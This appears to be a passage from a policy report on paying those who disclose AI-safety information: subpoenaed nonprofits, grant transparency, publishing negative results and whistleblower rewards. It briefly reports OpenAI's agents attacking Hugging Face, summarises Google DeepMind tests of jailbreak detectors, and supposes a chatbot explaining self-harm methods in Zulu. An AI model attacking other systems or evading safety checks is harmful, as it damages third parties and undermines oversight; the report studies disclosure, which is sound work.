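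### OpenAI's subpoenas

A small private nonprofit isn't subject to records laws, but it can be subpoenaed. The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, has one employee, its founder Tyler Johnston. In August 2025 a process server came to his home with demands from OpenAI. Field (2025) reports in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* that the company wanted to know who had funded the group, when and how much, and to see all its documents about OpenAI's governance and structure.

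OpenAI issued the subpoenas as part of its defence against Elon Musk, who had sued to stop it from becoming a for-profit company. Musk co-founded OpenAI but left its board in 2018, later started a rival company and in 2025 made an unsolicited $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI's assets (Fortune, 2026). At least seven nonprofits that had criticised OpenAI received subpoenas, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025).

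Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said one of the organizations, Encode, had filed a brief in Musk's case opposing the restructuring. He said the others had also seemed to oppose it and that Musk could in theory be backing them. The Decoder quotes an OpenAI lawyer as saying the main goal was "transparency in terms of who funded these organizations" and whether those funders owned shares in competitors.

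Whether a rival is paying a company's critics is a reasonable question, and the public has an interest in the answer too. But OpenAI could have found out with much less trouble. Johnston said he wouldn't have minded a question about Musk, and that his group's tax filing showed an income below $75,000. The San Francisco Foundation had already told OpenAI it had no relationship with Musk, but still received a subpoena. Concern about Musk's money also doesn't explain why OpenAI asked Encode for all its documents about SB 53, which Encode had helped to pass.

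The nonprofits' costs varied widely. Encode, which had three staff, found lawyers who worked for free. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said this saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. A $20,000 bill would have taken more than a quarter of the Midas Project's income. Johnston then tried to buy legal insurance, but every insurer he approached turned him down, and at least one said it was because of the dispute. The San Francisco Foundation, a large institution with its own executives and advisers, also found its subpoena far too broad, but one of its executives dismissed the subpoenas as a distraction from the restructuring.

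The Midas Project had interviewed former OpenAI employees in confidence for a report on the company. If it had handed over all the documents, OpenAI could have learned who they were. When a small group can't afford a lawyer to contest a demand for documents, whistleblowers can therefore be exposed.

Koenig (2025), in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*, reports that on 29 August a judge blocked OpenAI, at least for the time being, from seeking further evidence about Musk's bid and any involvement by Meta. But the subpoenas continued, and the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, received one on 2 October. By late October, Johnston had avoided handing over the full set of documents, and OpenAI was completing its restructuring.

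The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists the subpoenas among the reasons nonprofit leaders are uneasy about the foundation tied to OpenAI. A small group may hesitate to criticise an organisation that could demand its records and later offer it a grant.

### Putting the cost of openness in the budget

The simplest way to cover predictable costs is to include them in the grant. Since January 2023, the US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, has required applicants whose work will generate scientific data to plan how they will manage and share it. Applicants can budget for cleaning and documenting the data, removing details that identify patients, and paying a repository to store it. They can also use grant money to pay in advance for storage after the grant ends.

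This treats openness as part of the job. But many NIH grants have a maximum size, so a researcher who already needs the maximum has to do less research to cover data sharing. An AI safety funder could avoid this by adding the money on top of the research grant. In the invented example above, the 50 hours of reporting would raise a $40,000 grant to $42,000.

A budget line works well for tasks a funder can foresee, such as an annual report. It would work poorly for subpoenas, because most grantees would never need the money and the few who did would need far more than the budget line provided.

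### Paying charities to be evaluated

Charity evaluators have paid organisations for undergoing scrutiny, though mostly outside AI safety. GiveWell, which recommends charities mainly in global health, began offering $100,000 "participation grants" in 2014. Good Ventures' *GiveWell — Top Charity "Participation" Grants* explains that evaluation takes a lot of staff time and may not lead to a recommendation. To qualify, a charity had to complete the first round, let GiveWell publish a write-up and be promising enough for the next.

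Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE) pays much less. Under its *Charity Evaluation Handbook* (2025), a charity that makes a good-faith effort but isn't recommended gets at least $2,000. Participants have reported spending a median of 125 hours on the process, so the minimum payment comes to about $16 an hour. Under ACE's *Charity Handbook 2023* (2023), the minimum was $2,500 and recommended charities could receive it too.

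Unlike GiveWell's original scheme, ACE's doesn't require the charity to agree to any publication, so the payment compensates the charity for its time. Donors might therefore pay for an evaluation they never see, but a charity that needs the money doesn't have to accept a damaging review to get it.

ACE's payment comes with a restriction that seems inconsistent with transparency. Every participant signs a mutual non-disparagement agreement and may not say, for example, that ACE's review was poorly done. ACE explains that it keeps withdrawn evaluations confidential, so it couldn't defend itself against a false complaint about one. That is a fair reason to restrict complaints about withdrawn evaluations, but not about published reviews, which ACE could defend by pointing to the text.

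### Anonymity, delay and the right to reply

The LTFF showed its reports to grantees before publishing them, and sometimes left out a grantee's name or referred an applicant to a private donor. In December 2021 EA Funds made public reports explicitly optional. Asking for privacy would very rarely affect the decision for individuals and new organisations, but it might slightly lower an established organisation's chance of a grant.

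Leaving out a grantee's name doesn't always hide their identity, because in a field this small, colleagues may be able to guess it from a topic, a city and an amount. The fund manager who announced the policy thought that earlier anonymous reports had still been more detailed than people would like. A donor suggested publishing only totals, such as the amount spent on mental health support in a quarter. The LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has adopted something similar. EA Funds describes the new fund as "transparent by default", but grants that the fund and grantee agree to keep private will appear only in aggregated figures.

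Donors can see from totals what kind of work they are paying for, but not whether a grant went to a fund manager's friend. Someone independent, such as an auditor or trustee, would have to check that.

| Funder | What the public sees | Protection for the grantee |
|---|---|---|
| LTFF, from December 2021 | Reports on most grants | Anonymous report or none |
| Transformative AI Fund | Database and regular reports | Private grants appear only in totals |
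| Manifund | Proposal, name and amount raised | Little, since applications are public |
| Coefficient Giving | Database entry for most grants | Rare exceptions for safety, privacy or effectiveness |
| GiveWell | Reasons for each grant it recommends | Review before publication, and control over supporting documents |

Delaying disclosure helps when the danger is temporary. Coefficient Giving sometimes waits for a grantee to make its own announcement, and a group planning a campaign may need secrecy only until the campaign starts. Delay doesn't help someone who fears that an employer will find the record five years later.

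Giving grantees a right to comment before publication can correct mistakes, but it takes time. In an early post, Open Philanthropy described write-ups that took weeks or even months to negotiate, and acknowledged that it was generally hesitant to publish one that made a grantee very uncomfortable. Readers may therefore get a gentler account than the funder's actual view. Publishing the grantee's reply would let readers see both views, though a grantee who hopes for another grant may not want to argue with the funder in public.

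Since 2021, GiveWell has published write-ups only of the grants it recommends, according to its guide for potential grantees. This spares rejected organisations a bad public review, but it also means that donors get no warning and other applicants can't learn from the rejection.

### Legal cover

Legal help has to be in place before a dispute begins, as Johnston's failed search for insurance shows. A funder could buy a group policy for its grantees or keep a lawyer on call. Mann's supporters set up the Climate Science Legal Defense Fund in 2011 to help pay his legal bills, and it later helped other scientists. A similar fund for AI safety groups could spread the cost of rare but ruinous disputes.

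The party that demands the documents could also pay the cost of responding. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to cover the nonprofits' legal fees. If an outsider to a lawsuit objects to a subpoena and an American federal court orders compliance anyway, the court must protect the outsider from significant expense. But the outsider usually needs a lawyer to object.

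For some federally funded research, people can request the underlying data when the government has relied on the published findings to make a binding regulation. The agency can charge them a fee that includes the researcher's costs. Drafts, peer reviews and messages between colleagues are exempt. Mann's opponents wanted his messages with colleagues, and they used a state law that might have given them access.

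### Whether publicity deters people and payment attracts them

The evidence that publicity deters applicants is anecdotal. EA Funds changed its policy because several people said they weren't applying for fear of a public report. Nobody knows how many others felt the same way, or how good their projects were.

Some grantees want privacy. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues report that in the 11 months to March 2024, 25 LTFF grantees, who received $790,251 in total, asked for anonymous reports. Another 13, who received $529,819, asked for no report. Their grants averaged about $35,000, below the fund's lifetime average of about $42,000, so the wish for privacy wasn't confined to unusually large grants. But some of these grantees might have applied even without the option of privacy. Comparing applications before and after December 2021 would help test this, although funding for AI safety changed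 so much in 2022 that the result would be hard to interpret.

It is just as hard to tell whether payment attracts participants. GiveWell (2017) reported that nine of the 23 organisations it had invited to apply since 2013 declined, even though it offered $100,000 for most of that time. More might have declined without the money, but there was no comparison group, and some may have refused before the payments began.

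ACE's $2,000 participation grant probably persuades very few charities to be evaluated. ACE expected to recommend about half of the charities it evaluated in 2025, and a recommendation brings at least $200,000. For a charity with an even chance, the recommendation is worth at least $100,000 on average, and the grant is worth $1,000 because only charities that aren't recommended receive it. ACE says charities also commonly decline because they disagree with its methods or have no great need for more money, and $2,000 is unlikely to change their minds. The payment is easier to defend as fair treatment of charities that gave up three weeks of work and got no recommendation.

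### Is the grant itself the payment?

A sceptic could say that the grant already compensates grantees for the scrutiny. Nobody has to apply, the funder explains its rules in advance, and a person who accepts $60,000 of other people's money can reasonably be expected to account for it. Grantees who find the publicity too unpleasant can ask for more money or turn the grant down.

This is convincing for ordinary reporting. A grantee who knows a short public report is due can include the time in the budget, and donors shouldn't have to pay extra to learn what their money funded. It is less convincing when few funders support the work, since an applicant with one possible funder can't bargain over the terms. It also doesn't cover rejected applicants, who may have spent weeks on the process and received nothing.

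The argument is weakest for costs nobody could have foreseen. Johnston could not have budgeted for a subpoena in a lawsuit between a billionaire and one of the world's most valuable companies. Even if he had guessed one might come, a grant large enough to cover it would have looked absurd to any funder. For an individual, a shared legal fund would be much cheaper than a bigger grant, because it pays only when somebody needs a lawyer.

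## Researchers who publish negative results

When a grantee's six-month project fails, the funder usually finds out, but the rest of the field may not. The grantee can explain the failure in a short final report and move on to something more promising. Other researchers may then spend months reaching the same negative result.

### Why failed experiments stay unpublished

A failure can take longer to write up than a success. If a new method fails, readers will want to know whether the researcher used too little data, chose the wrong settings or made a mistake in the code. Ruling these out takes more experiments on a project the researcher has already abandoned. *Reproducibility* adds that negative findings can conflict with the wishes of the work's funders.

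Readers may also blame the researcher for a negative result. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* points out that some experiments fail because the method was flawed, others are sound but get a negative answer, and sometimes nobody can tell which happened. A reader who doesn't know the author may well assume the experiment was flawed.

McGreivy and Hakim argue in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024) that university careers and well-paid industry jobs in scientific machine learning depend on the presumption that it will be useful. A researcher who publishes evidence against its usefulness weakens the case for their own specialism. McGreivy and Hakim also offer a kinder explanation for the shortage of published negative results, which is that people trying to find out where machine learning helps are less interested in where it doesn't.

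### Ten teams with the same bad idea

Suppose ten AI safety teams independently have the same idea for detecting when a chatbot is lying, and the idea doesn't work. Each team spends 200 hours finding this out. If none of them publishes the result, they spend 2,000 hours in total. If the first team spends another 60 hours writing up its failure and the other nine read the paper before starting, the total is 260 hours. The first team does all the extra work and saves no time for itself. Even if only three other teams read the paper, it would save them 600 hours, ten times the time it took to write.

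Unpublished failures may do more harm by misleading developers than by wasting time. If each test has a 5 percent chance of showing a success by luck, the chance that at least one of the ten teams gets a false success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. That team will probably publish. Anyone who searches the literature will then find one success and no failures, and a developer might start using a lie detector that doesn't work.

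Some repetition is useful, because the first team may have got it wrong. But a second team will probably make the same choices unless it knows about the first attempt and can change something.

### How many results go missing

Unpublished studies are hard to count. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, counted them by following 221 survey experiments run through a single American funding programme, which gave them a full list of the studies, published or not. Reviewers had approved every proposal in advance, so poor design can't easily explain why some results never appeared.

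Strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than null results, which showed no effect. *Publication bias in social sciences* (2014), EASE's summary for science editors, reports that only 20 percent of the null results were published.

Most of the unpublished null results never reached a journal, because researchers wrote up only about a third of their null results, compared with nearly all of their strong ones. About six in ten of the null results they wrote up were published, which is close to the rate for strong results. Researchers may have written up only their best null results, so this doesn't prove that journals treated null results fairly. But the low write-up rate suggests that a journal won't receive many null results merely by announcing that it welcomes them.

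This evidence is about social science, where a study is often a single survey. A machine learning researcher may run hundreds of experiments for one paper, and nobody keeps a list of them.

The best recent data on negative results in machine learning cover one small area, the use of neural networks to solve equations that describe the flow of air, water and other fluids. McGreivy and Hakim looked for every article up to April 2023 that compared the speed of such a method with that of an ordinary solver. They found 82, of which 76 claimed that machine learning did better and four that it did worse. In a separate random sample of 232 abstracts that mentioned results, none reported only negative results.

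In 60 of the 76 articles that claimed to beat the ordinary method, the comparison was unfair, for example because the ordinary method was computing a far more accurate answer. When McGreivy and Hakim reran ten of the comparisons with a stronger ordinary method, it did better in seven. So some negative results have already been published as positive ones.

To test for biased reporting, McGreivy and Hakim compared the 76 articles that claimed to beat ordinary solvers with 60 others about a type of neural network known to be slower than those solvers. Of the 76, 80 percent mentioned speed or the amount of computation needed in the abstract. Of the 60, only 8 percent did, and only 12 percent mentioned either anywhere. Researchers seem to report speed mainly when it makes their method look good. McGreivy and Hakim call their findings evidence of biased reporting rather than proof, because other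 factors could have contributed, though they aren't sure which. There is no comparable count for AI safety research.

### A failure that Google DeepMind published

A language model represents text as long lists of numbers that people can't read. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) break those lists into separate "features", which researchers hope will match concepts such as anger or deception. By 2025, many researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, had invested heavily in SAEs.

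That year Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of whether SAEs helped with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They trained detectors on prompts that included some jailbreaks, then tested them on jailbreaks the detectors hadn't seen. They expected SAEs to do well because a detector built from a few real concepts should be harder to fool. They compared the SAEs with a linear probe, a classifier that takes little compute and works directly on the model's internal numbers.

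| Detector | Familiar kinds of prompt | New kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| One SAE feature | Poor | Poor |
| About 20 SAE features | Good | Distinctly worse than the probe |

The failure then required extra work from the team. They retrained the SAEs on chat data in several ways, in case poor training was to blame, but this closed only about half the gap. They also admitted that the comparison might be slightly unfair to SAEs, which had helped them find and remove misleading patterns in the data. Without that help, the probes might have learned those patterns and done worse.

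Other groups had found similar failures, and the team decided to give SAE research lower priority. The team also suggested that the field had over-invested in SAEs, which is useful information for a student choosing a thesis topic.

Smith and colleagues published all this as informal notes because they didn't think it suited a paper. An earlier update from Google DeepMind used the same format for negative results and other findings that didn't meet the team's standard for a paper. Informal notes take less time to prepare, which lowers k, the effort of disclosing.

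A salaried team can publish negative results with little risk. Its members get paid whether or not the method works, most already have a reputation, and they can start another line of research if they abandon one. A student needs papers to get a job, and informal notes count for little. An independent grantee may have to apply for more money in month five of a six-month grant, with only a failed method to show. Some funders say they like to support risky work, but the grantee can't be sure they will still support it after it fails.

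Publishing the SAE result also did Google little harm. A company would need more candour to report that a safety feature in a product it sells doesn't work.

Students sometimes publish failures successfully. Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels, then students at MIT, compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with simpler methods in several settings where they expected SAEs to have an advantage. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they describe being "initially tricked by promising results", which disappeared whenever they found a strong enough alternative method. They found this discouraging because they had wanted SAEs to work better. Their paper, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), appeared at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. But two of their co-authors also worked on the Google DeepMind study, and a student without such backing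 might have found it harder to convince reviewers that the failure was real.

Their early draft, from February 2025, noted that there were few negative results about SAEs. A year later, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) referred to a growing number of them in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, and added another. They tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of the four leading designs found only 7 to 9 percent of those features, even though they reproduced the data fairly well. The first published failures may have made it easier to publish the next ones, or perhaps more people were testing SAEs by then.

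### Accepting a paper before the results are known

In a registered report, a journal reviews the question and the methods before the researcher collects any data. If the plan is good, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, provided the researcher sticks to the plan. The researcher still has to write the paper, but no longer risks spending weeks on one that journals will reject because its results are negative.

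In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96 percent of the ordinary papers but only 44 percent of the registered reports. They consider it plausible that less publication bias, fewer false positives or both contributed to the gap.

Part of the gap may reflect who chooses registered reports. A researcher who expects success has little reason to wait for a review before starting, while someone who wants to repeat a famous study and doubts it will hold up has good reason to get a promise of publication first. Registered reports would then contain more negative results even if ordinary journals published everything.

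That can't easily explain the whole gap, though. Researchers commonly aim for a study large enough to detect a real effect 80 percent of the time. Even if every hypothesis in the ordinary papers were true, such studies would succeed only about 80 percent of the time, not 96. So unless those studies were unusually sensitive, at least 16 of the 52 percentage points must have some other cause. A journal could test this better by randomly assigning a format to authors willing to use either.

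McGreivy and Hakim want machine learning conferences to accept registered reports. The format would be awkward for quick experiments, because a researcher could secretly run one and then register a plan whose outcome they already knew. It would work better for a large training run or a long study with human participants, which few people could afford to do twice.

### Workshops, conferences and prizes

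The Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP (natural language processing) accepts papers on fairly ordinary failures. Topics in its 2026 call included misleading evaluation metrics, contaminated test data and unforeseen consequences in systems of AI agents. Researchers can publish there without overturning a theory, but a workshop paper usually helps a career less than a main conference paper.

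NeurIPS (2026), one of the biggest main conferences, now lets authors label a submission "Negative Results", but warned that the bar for significance and originality would be high. One of its example papers showed that standard explanations for why neural networks cope with new data were inadequate. Another proved that several definitions of fairness can't all hold at once. A student whose lie detector didn't work doesn't have a result of comparable significance.

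A high bar is understandable when reviewers already have too much to read, but it means the label mostly helps people whose papers might have been accepted without it.

In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) propose a separate conference track for refutations and critiques of published work. This would help researchers who discover that another team's reported success was really a failure. They risk more than researchers who report their own failures, because the other team may later review their papers or job applications.

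The European College of Neuropsychopharmacology has also offered a €10,000 prize for negative results in brain research. If 100 equally good papers competed for such a prize, each author could expect €100 on average, which is poor pay for 60 hours of writing. Most of the prize's value is in the honour, as with prizes for whistleblowers.

### Paying people to find errors

The ERROR programme at the University of Bern pays people to check influential psychology papers. It is modelled on bug bounties, but it also pays for checks that find nothing. According to Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors*, a reviewer earns up to 1,000 Swiss francs for checking a paper, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 francs that depends on how serious the errors are. The paper's authors get 250 francs for sharing their data and answering questions, and another 250 if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none.

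ERROR began in February 2024 with 250,000 francs to check 100 papers over four years. It needs the authors' consent, partly because only they can supply the data and code. By August 2024, authors had agreed for only 17 of the 134 papers it had selected. Some of the other authors had lost their data or couldn't legally share it, but most didn't reply.

Understandably, 500 francs doesn't persuade them. An author who suspects a serious error could lose far more than that in reputation, and the second payment goes only to authors who had no serious error to worry about. The papers in the programme are therefore probably better than average. Jan Wessel, the first author to take part, was unusually relaxed. After the reviewer found only minor errors, Wessel ran a simulation and estimated a 96 percent chance of at least one more.

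Checkers also take risks, because they are often doctoral students or recent graduates and the authors they criticise may be senior people in the same field. The University of Bern's *ERROR* page says that people who look for errors have "little to gain and much to lose". The fee pays checkers for their time, but it wouldn't make up for losing a job because someone on the hiring committee resented their criticism.

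The organisers had applied for money to extend the programme to AI research. By the time anyone extends it, software may be doing much of the checking. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested AI systems on papers that evaluate public policies. Early reasoning models caught about 30 percent of errors. In July 2026 a model caught 99 percent in a test with a single error per paper, and the cheapest way to catch half of all errors cost about a ninetieth of what it had a year earlier. People still have to supply the data, rule out false alarms and tell professors about their mistakes.

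### Legal duties to report trials

United States law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on a public register, even when the treatment failed, generally within a year of finishing the main data collection.

Many researchers don't publish negative results. In *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. About 41 percent had reported on time, and 64 percent had reported at all. The government could have fined late sponsors more than $10,000 a day, but had not fined anyone.

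European figures suggest that resources affect whether results get reported. Goldacre and colleagues (2018) found that sponsors had posted the results required by European rules for about half of 7,274 trials. Companies had done so for 68 percent of their trials, but universities and other non-commercial sponsors for only 11 percent. Drug companies are not known for publishing their failures willingly, but they have staff to file the paperwork, while a university researcher often has to do it alone. A duty to report may achieve little unless someone also pays for the time it takes.

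These studies were possible because sponsors have to register trials before starting them, so anyone can see which results are missing. AI research has no such register. One might be reasonable for the safety tests that frontier developers run before releasing a model, though registering every small experiment would be absurd.

Funders can create a milder duty. BITSS's *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* notes that Franco and colleagues suggested imposing costs on researchers who don't write up funded studies. For instance, a funder might withhold the last $2,000 of a $40,000 grant until the write-up is public. But the grantee would be writing it for free unless the original budget covered that work.

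### Whether payment invites weak experiments

If a funder paid $2,000 for any report of a failed method, the easiest way to earn the money would be to run an experiment too small to reliably detect whether the method works. When a method does work, a good experiment might wrongly report failure 20 percent of the time and a tiny one 80 percent, so tiny experiments would earn the payment for a false result four times as often.

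Although this is a good reason not to pay researchers for negative outcomes, they could still be paid for sound experiments whatever the result. In registered reports, reviewers similarly judge a study's design before anyone knows what it will find. In *Initial evidence of research quality of registered reports* (2021), 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers. The registered reports scored higher for rigour and overall quality, and about the same for novelty. The format may not explain the whole difference, since it may attract more careful researchers, but the study gives no sign that guaranteed publication makes people lazy.

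Rewarding success also encourages weak experiments, as the 60 unfair comparisons in fluid research show. McGreivy and Hakim would let a conference reject a paper for inadequate testing, but not for failing to beat the standard method. Funders could use the same rule.

They would also have to decide which failures to pay for. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* warns that a flood of careless failure reports could be worse than none. It suggests that a well-designed experiment with a negative result is almost always informative, but that a botched experiment is worth describing only if others are likely to make the same mistake.

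### Whether AI has made failures cheaper to publish

AI has almost certainly made papers easier to write. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott report that it can now produce whole policy evaluations that look like real papers. Submissions to ICLR, another leading machine learning conference, rose from about 7,000 in 2024 to nearly 20,000 in 2026, though growth in the field must explain some of the increase.

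AI saves less time if most of the work is not writing. Suppose 25 of the first team's 60 hours went on writing and 35 on extra experiments to show that the failure was real. If AI cuts the writing to five hours, the team still has to spend 40. AI agents can run some of the experiments too, but the team has to check their work and report the failure under its own name. Nobody seems to have measured whether negative results now make up a larger share of papers.

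*Dead Science Walking* (2026) argues that AI systems trained on a literature with too few failures will learn too little about how ideas turn out to be wrong. If so, an AI research assistant might recommend the lie detector to an eleventh team. It is still unknown whether models overestimate the chance of success. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* proposes to test this by asking them to predict the outcomes of completed clinical trials.

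There is better evidence that models can learn from failures. The same paper cites a 2025 study in which Toniato and colleagues trained language models on failed chemical reactions as well as successful ones, and the models' predictions improved. AI developers are short of new human-written text, so they might be willing to pay for records of failed experiments. That would give researchers a reason to write them up, but a record sold exclusively to one developer wouldn't save the other nine teams any time.

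## Should disclosers be compensated, and who should pay

Some people who want to pay disclosers aim to compensate them for their losses, while others aim to buy more information. Among opponents of payment, some would protect disclosers from punishment but not pay them, some think disclosure is part of the job, and some would make companies publish the information so that no employee has to.

### Repaying the loss

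In 2013 the British charity Public Concern at Work, now called Protect, consulted on whistleblowing and asked about financial rewards. Most respondents opposed them. *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers* (2014), a note by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority, reports that those in favour mainly argued that whistleblowers serve the public and can suffer personally for it. Mondaq's *Budget 2025 HMRC whistleblower scheme a welcome change*, a commentary on rewards at Britain's tax authority, likewise calls for compensation that reflects the effect on a whistleblower's wellbeing, reputation and career.

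This argument is about fairness, so it doesn't depend on whether payment changes anyone's behaviour. An employee who would have spoken whatever the personal loss has as good a claim to compensation as one who hesitated. The claim covers only the loss, however valuable the information was.

It is less clear who owes the money, since nobody can bill every user who benefits. American courts have long let an injured rescuer sue the person whose carelessness created the danger. By the same reasoning, a developer that hid a danger should pay the employee who exposed it. But when a team publishes a failure that involved no wrongdoing, only those who benefit are left to pay.

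### Paying for information

Grunewald supports awards for reporting chip smuggling because they would expose violations that the government would otherwise miss. The discloser's loss matters mainly because it affects how large the award must be and how soon it must be paid. He doubts that an insider would risk a career for a reward that might take a decade to arrive.

Nick Ephgrave, director of Britain's Serious Fraud Office in 2025, has made a similar case. *A sign of things to come* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, reports his view that the lack of incentives may be significantly reducing the number of leads his office receives.

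This view treats payment as a tool for getting new information to officials, so the amount doesn't depend on what the discloser loses. Someone could receive a large sum without losing anything. The view also implies, though it seems harsh, that a person who loses everything should get nothing if they tell officials nothing new.

### Protecting people without paying them

Britain's financial regulators, the FCA and PRA, rejected rewards for whistleblowers in 2014 after visiting the American agencies that pay them. They found that the awards went to a small number of people and did nothing for everyone else. In Britain, fewer than 1 percent of whistleblowing cases led to a financial penalty, because most reports resulted in closer supervision instead. The regulators also feared malicious reports, people luring others into crimes to report them, and damage to companies' own reporting channels.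 Whistleblowers had told the regulators that they would prefer better protection for everyone to large payments for a few.

The regulators rejected rewards for whistleblowers, not compensation. They pointed out that a British employment tribunal can award a whistleblower unlimited compensation. They therefore came close to supporting repayment of a dismissed employee's losses, although the employee has to win a case first.

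Their argument that there was no evidence that awards brought in more or better reports is now out of date. The SEC's programme was only about three years old when they studied it, and later research on the False Claims Act found that stronger rewards brought more lawsuits, apparently without lowering their quality.

Britain has since begun to pay large rewards for tax information. Under a scheme launched in late 2025, HMRC, the tax authority, can pay an informant 15 to 30 percent of the additional tax recovered, according to Macfarlanes' *New HMRC reward scheme for whistleblowers introduced*. *HMRC Kicks Off Tax Fraud Whistleblower Reward Program* (Janes, 2026) gives the minimum recovery as £1.5 million, so the smallest award would be about £225,000. Clifford Chance reports that the government is exploring financial incentives for whistleblowers more widely, and Kingsley Napley (2025) reports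 that the Serious Fraud Office planned to "progress whistleblower incentivisation reform" in 2025–26.

This kind of reward suits tax much better than AI safety, because a good tax tip brings in money to share with the whistleblower. The regulators' complaint that rewards leave most whistleblowers with nothing is therefore stronger for AI safety.

### Disclosure as part of the job

The FCA and PRA also argued that it would be hard to justify rewarding people for "performing what is arguably their regulatory duty". Financial firms and their approved staff already have to be open with regulators. The two regulators warned that large payments to high earners for doing a public duty could make finance seem even more detached from the rest of society. Taxpayers might well feel the same about restoring $2 million in shares to an AI researcher.

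AI safety researchers have no comparable professional duty, since no regulator approves them or can bar them from the profession. If such a duty were created without strong protection, researchers would risk dismissal by their company for speaking and punishment by the regulator for keeping quiet.

Even people who have a duty to disclose shouldn't necessarily bear the cost of doing so. Firefighters have a duty to enter burning buildings, and they still get sick pay if they are injured. A duty to disclose is an argument against paying bonuses for speaking up, but only a weak argument against compensating people for their losses.

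### Making institutions disclose

If a company has to publish its own failures, fewer employees have to risk their careers to reveal them. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks every frontier developer to let independent evaluators work inside it with the same access as highly privileged employees and publish their findings. Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked his OpenAI shares so he could criticise the company, signed it.

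Supporters of institutional disclosure disagree about whether it should be compulsory. Londono (2026) welcomes a voluntary agreement as a step towards self-regulation (*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank). But Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a technology research centre at Harvard, thinks that reducing the risks will take legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers (quoted in Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

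### How the positions apply to four cases

These invented cases cover the four groups:

- A safety researcher tells California's attorney general that their employer skipped monitoring it had publicly promised. The company dismisses them, and they lose $2 million in shares. They would have spoken up whatever it cost.
- An outsider spends 60 hours showing that a chatbot explains methods of self-harm in Zulu. The company fixes the flaw, pays nothing and closes the account.
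- A grantee who studies AI companies receives a subpoena from one of them and runs up a $20,000 legal bill.
- A team spends 60 hours writing up a lie detector that doesn't work, which saves other teams 600 hours.

| Position | Employee | Outside researcher | Grantee | Author of negative result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repay the loss | $2 million | 60 hours' pay and the account | $20,000 | 60 hours' pay |
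| Pay for extra information | Nothing | A bounty, if it brings more reports | Legal cover, if fear of bills deters good applicants | Payment for writing up sound work |
| Protect without paying | The job and lost pay, after winning a claim | The account | Help to resist the subpoena | Nothing |
| Professional duty | Salary only | No clear duty | Ordinary reporting costs only | Salary or grant only |
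| Institutions disclose | The company should have reported it | The company should have tested in Zulu | No help | The laboratory should publish failures |

The two positions differ most in the employee's case. Repaying the loss gives them $2 million, while paying only for extra information gives them nothing, because they would have spoken anyway. In practice, no fund could identify such people, and trying would give them a reason to feign reluctance. A fund meant to encourage hesitant people will therefore also pay people who needed no encouragement, so both positions can support the same scheme, though for different reasons.

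Some of the disagreement is about whether the discloser chose the loss. The grantee didn't choose to receive a subpoena, whereas the employee knew the risk and spoke anyway. But the employee faced that choice only because the company broke its promise and then punished them for reporting it. If choosing to disclose disqualified people from compensation, it would go mostly to those who disclosed by accident.

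A fair scheme also needs a rule for disclosures that are wrong or reveal more than necessary. Few people would want to compensate an employee who published a model's entire code to prove that the company had skipped one test. Honest mistakes are harder to judge. Suppose, as before, that an employee faces a 60 percent chance of losing $2 million, plus $100,000 in other costs, and values speaking out at $500,000. A fund will repay the $2 million loss, but only if the warning proves correct. If there is a 20 percent chance that the warning is mistaken, the employee's expected cost is $340,000, and the employee speaks. At a 50 percent chance, it is $700,000, and the employee stays silent. Early warnings are the most likely to be mistaken, so a fund meant to encourage them has to cover employees who reasonably believed their warnings were correct.

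Money's effect on motives is less of a concern with compensation than with rewards, because someone who only gets back what they lost gains little by exaggerating. The FCA and PRA were particularly worried that a court might distrust a witness who stood to gain from a conviction. The Mondaq commentary replies that the Serious Fraud Office wants rewards for intelligence, not evidence. If a tip from an employee at an AI company leads investigators to computer logs, prosecutors can rely on the logs instead of the employee's testimony.

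People who would pay only for extra information also have to ask whether it would have come out anyway. Often it would have, but later. Koch and his co-authors write that OpenAI revealed its agents' attack on Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. They add that OpenAI kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. Altman responded that the company had not been as fast as it would have liked. An insider who had spoken in the first week would mainly have made the information public sooner, which could be worth a lot if the agents were still attacking other systems.

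### The employers' case for confidentiality

AI companies have good reasons to limit what employees and evaluators disclose, whoever pays for the disclosure. LawAI explains that a developer has less reason to invest in research if competitors can soon obtain its breakthroughs. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work. Some of the information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training.

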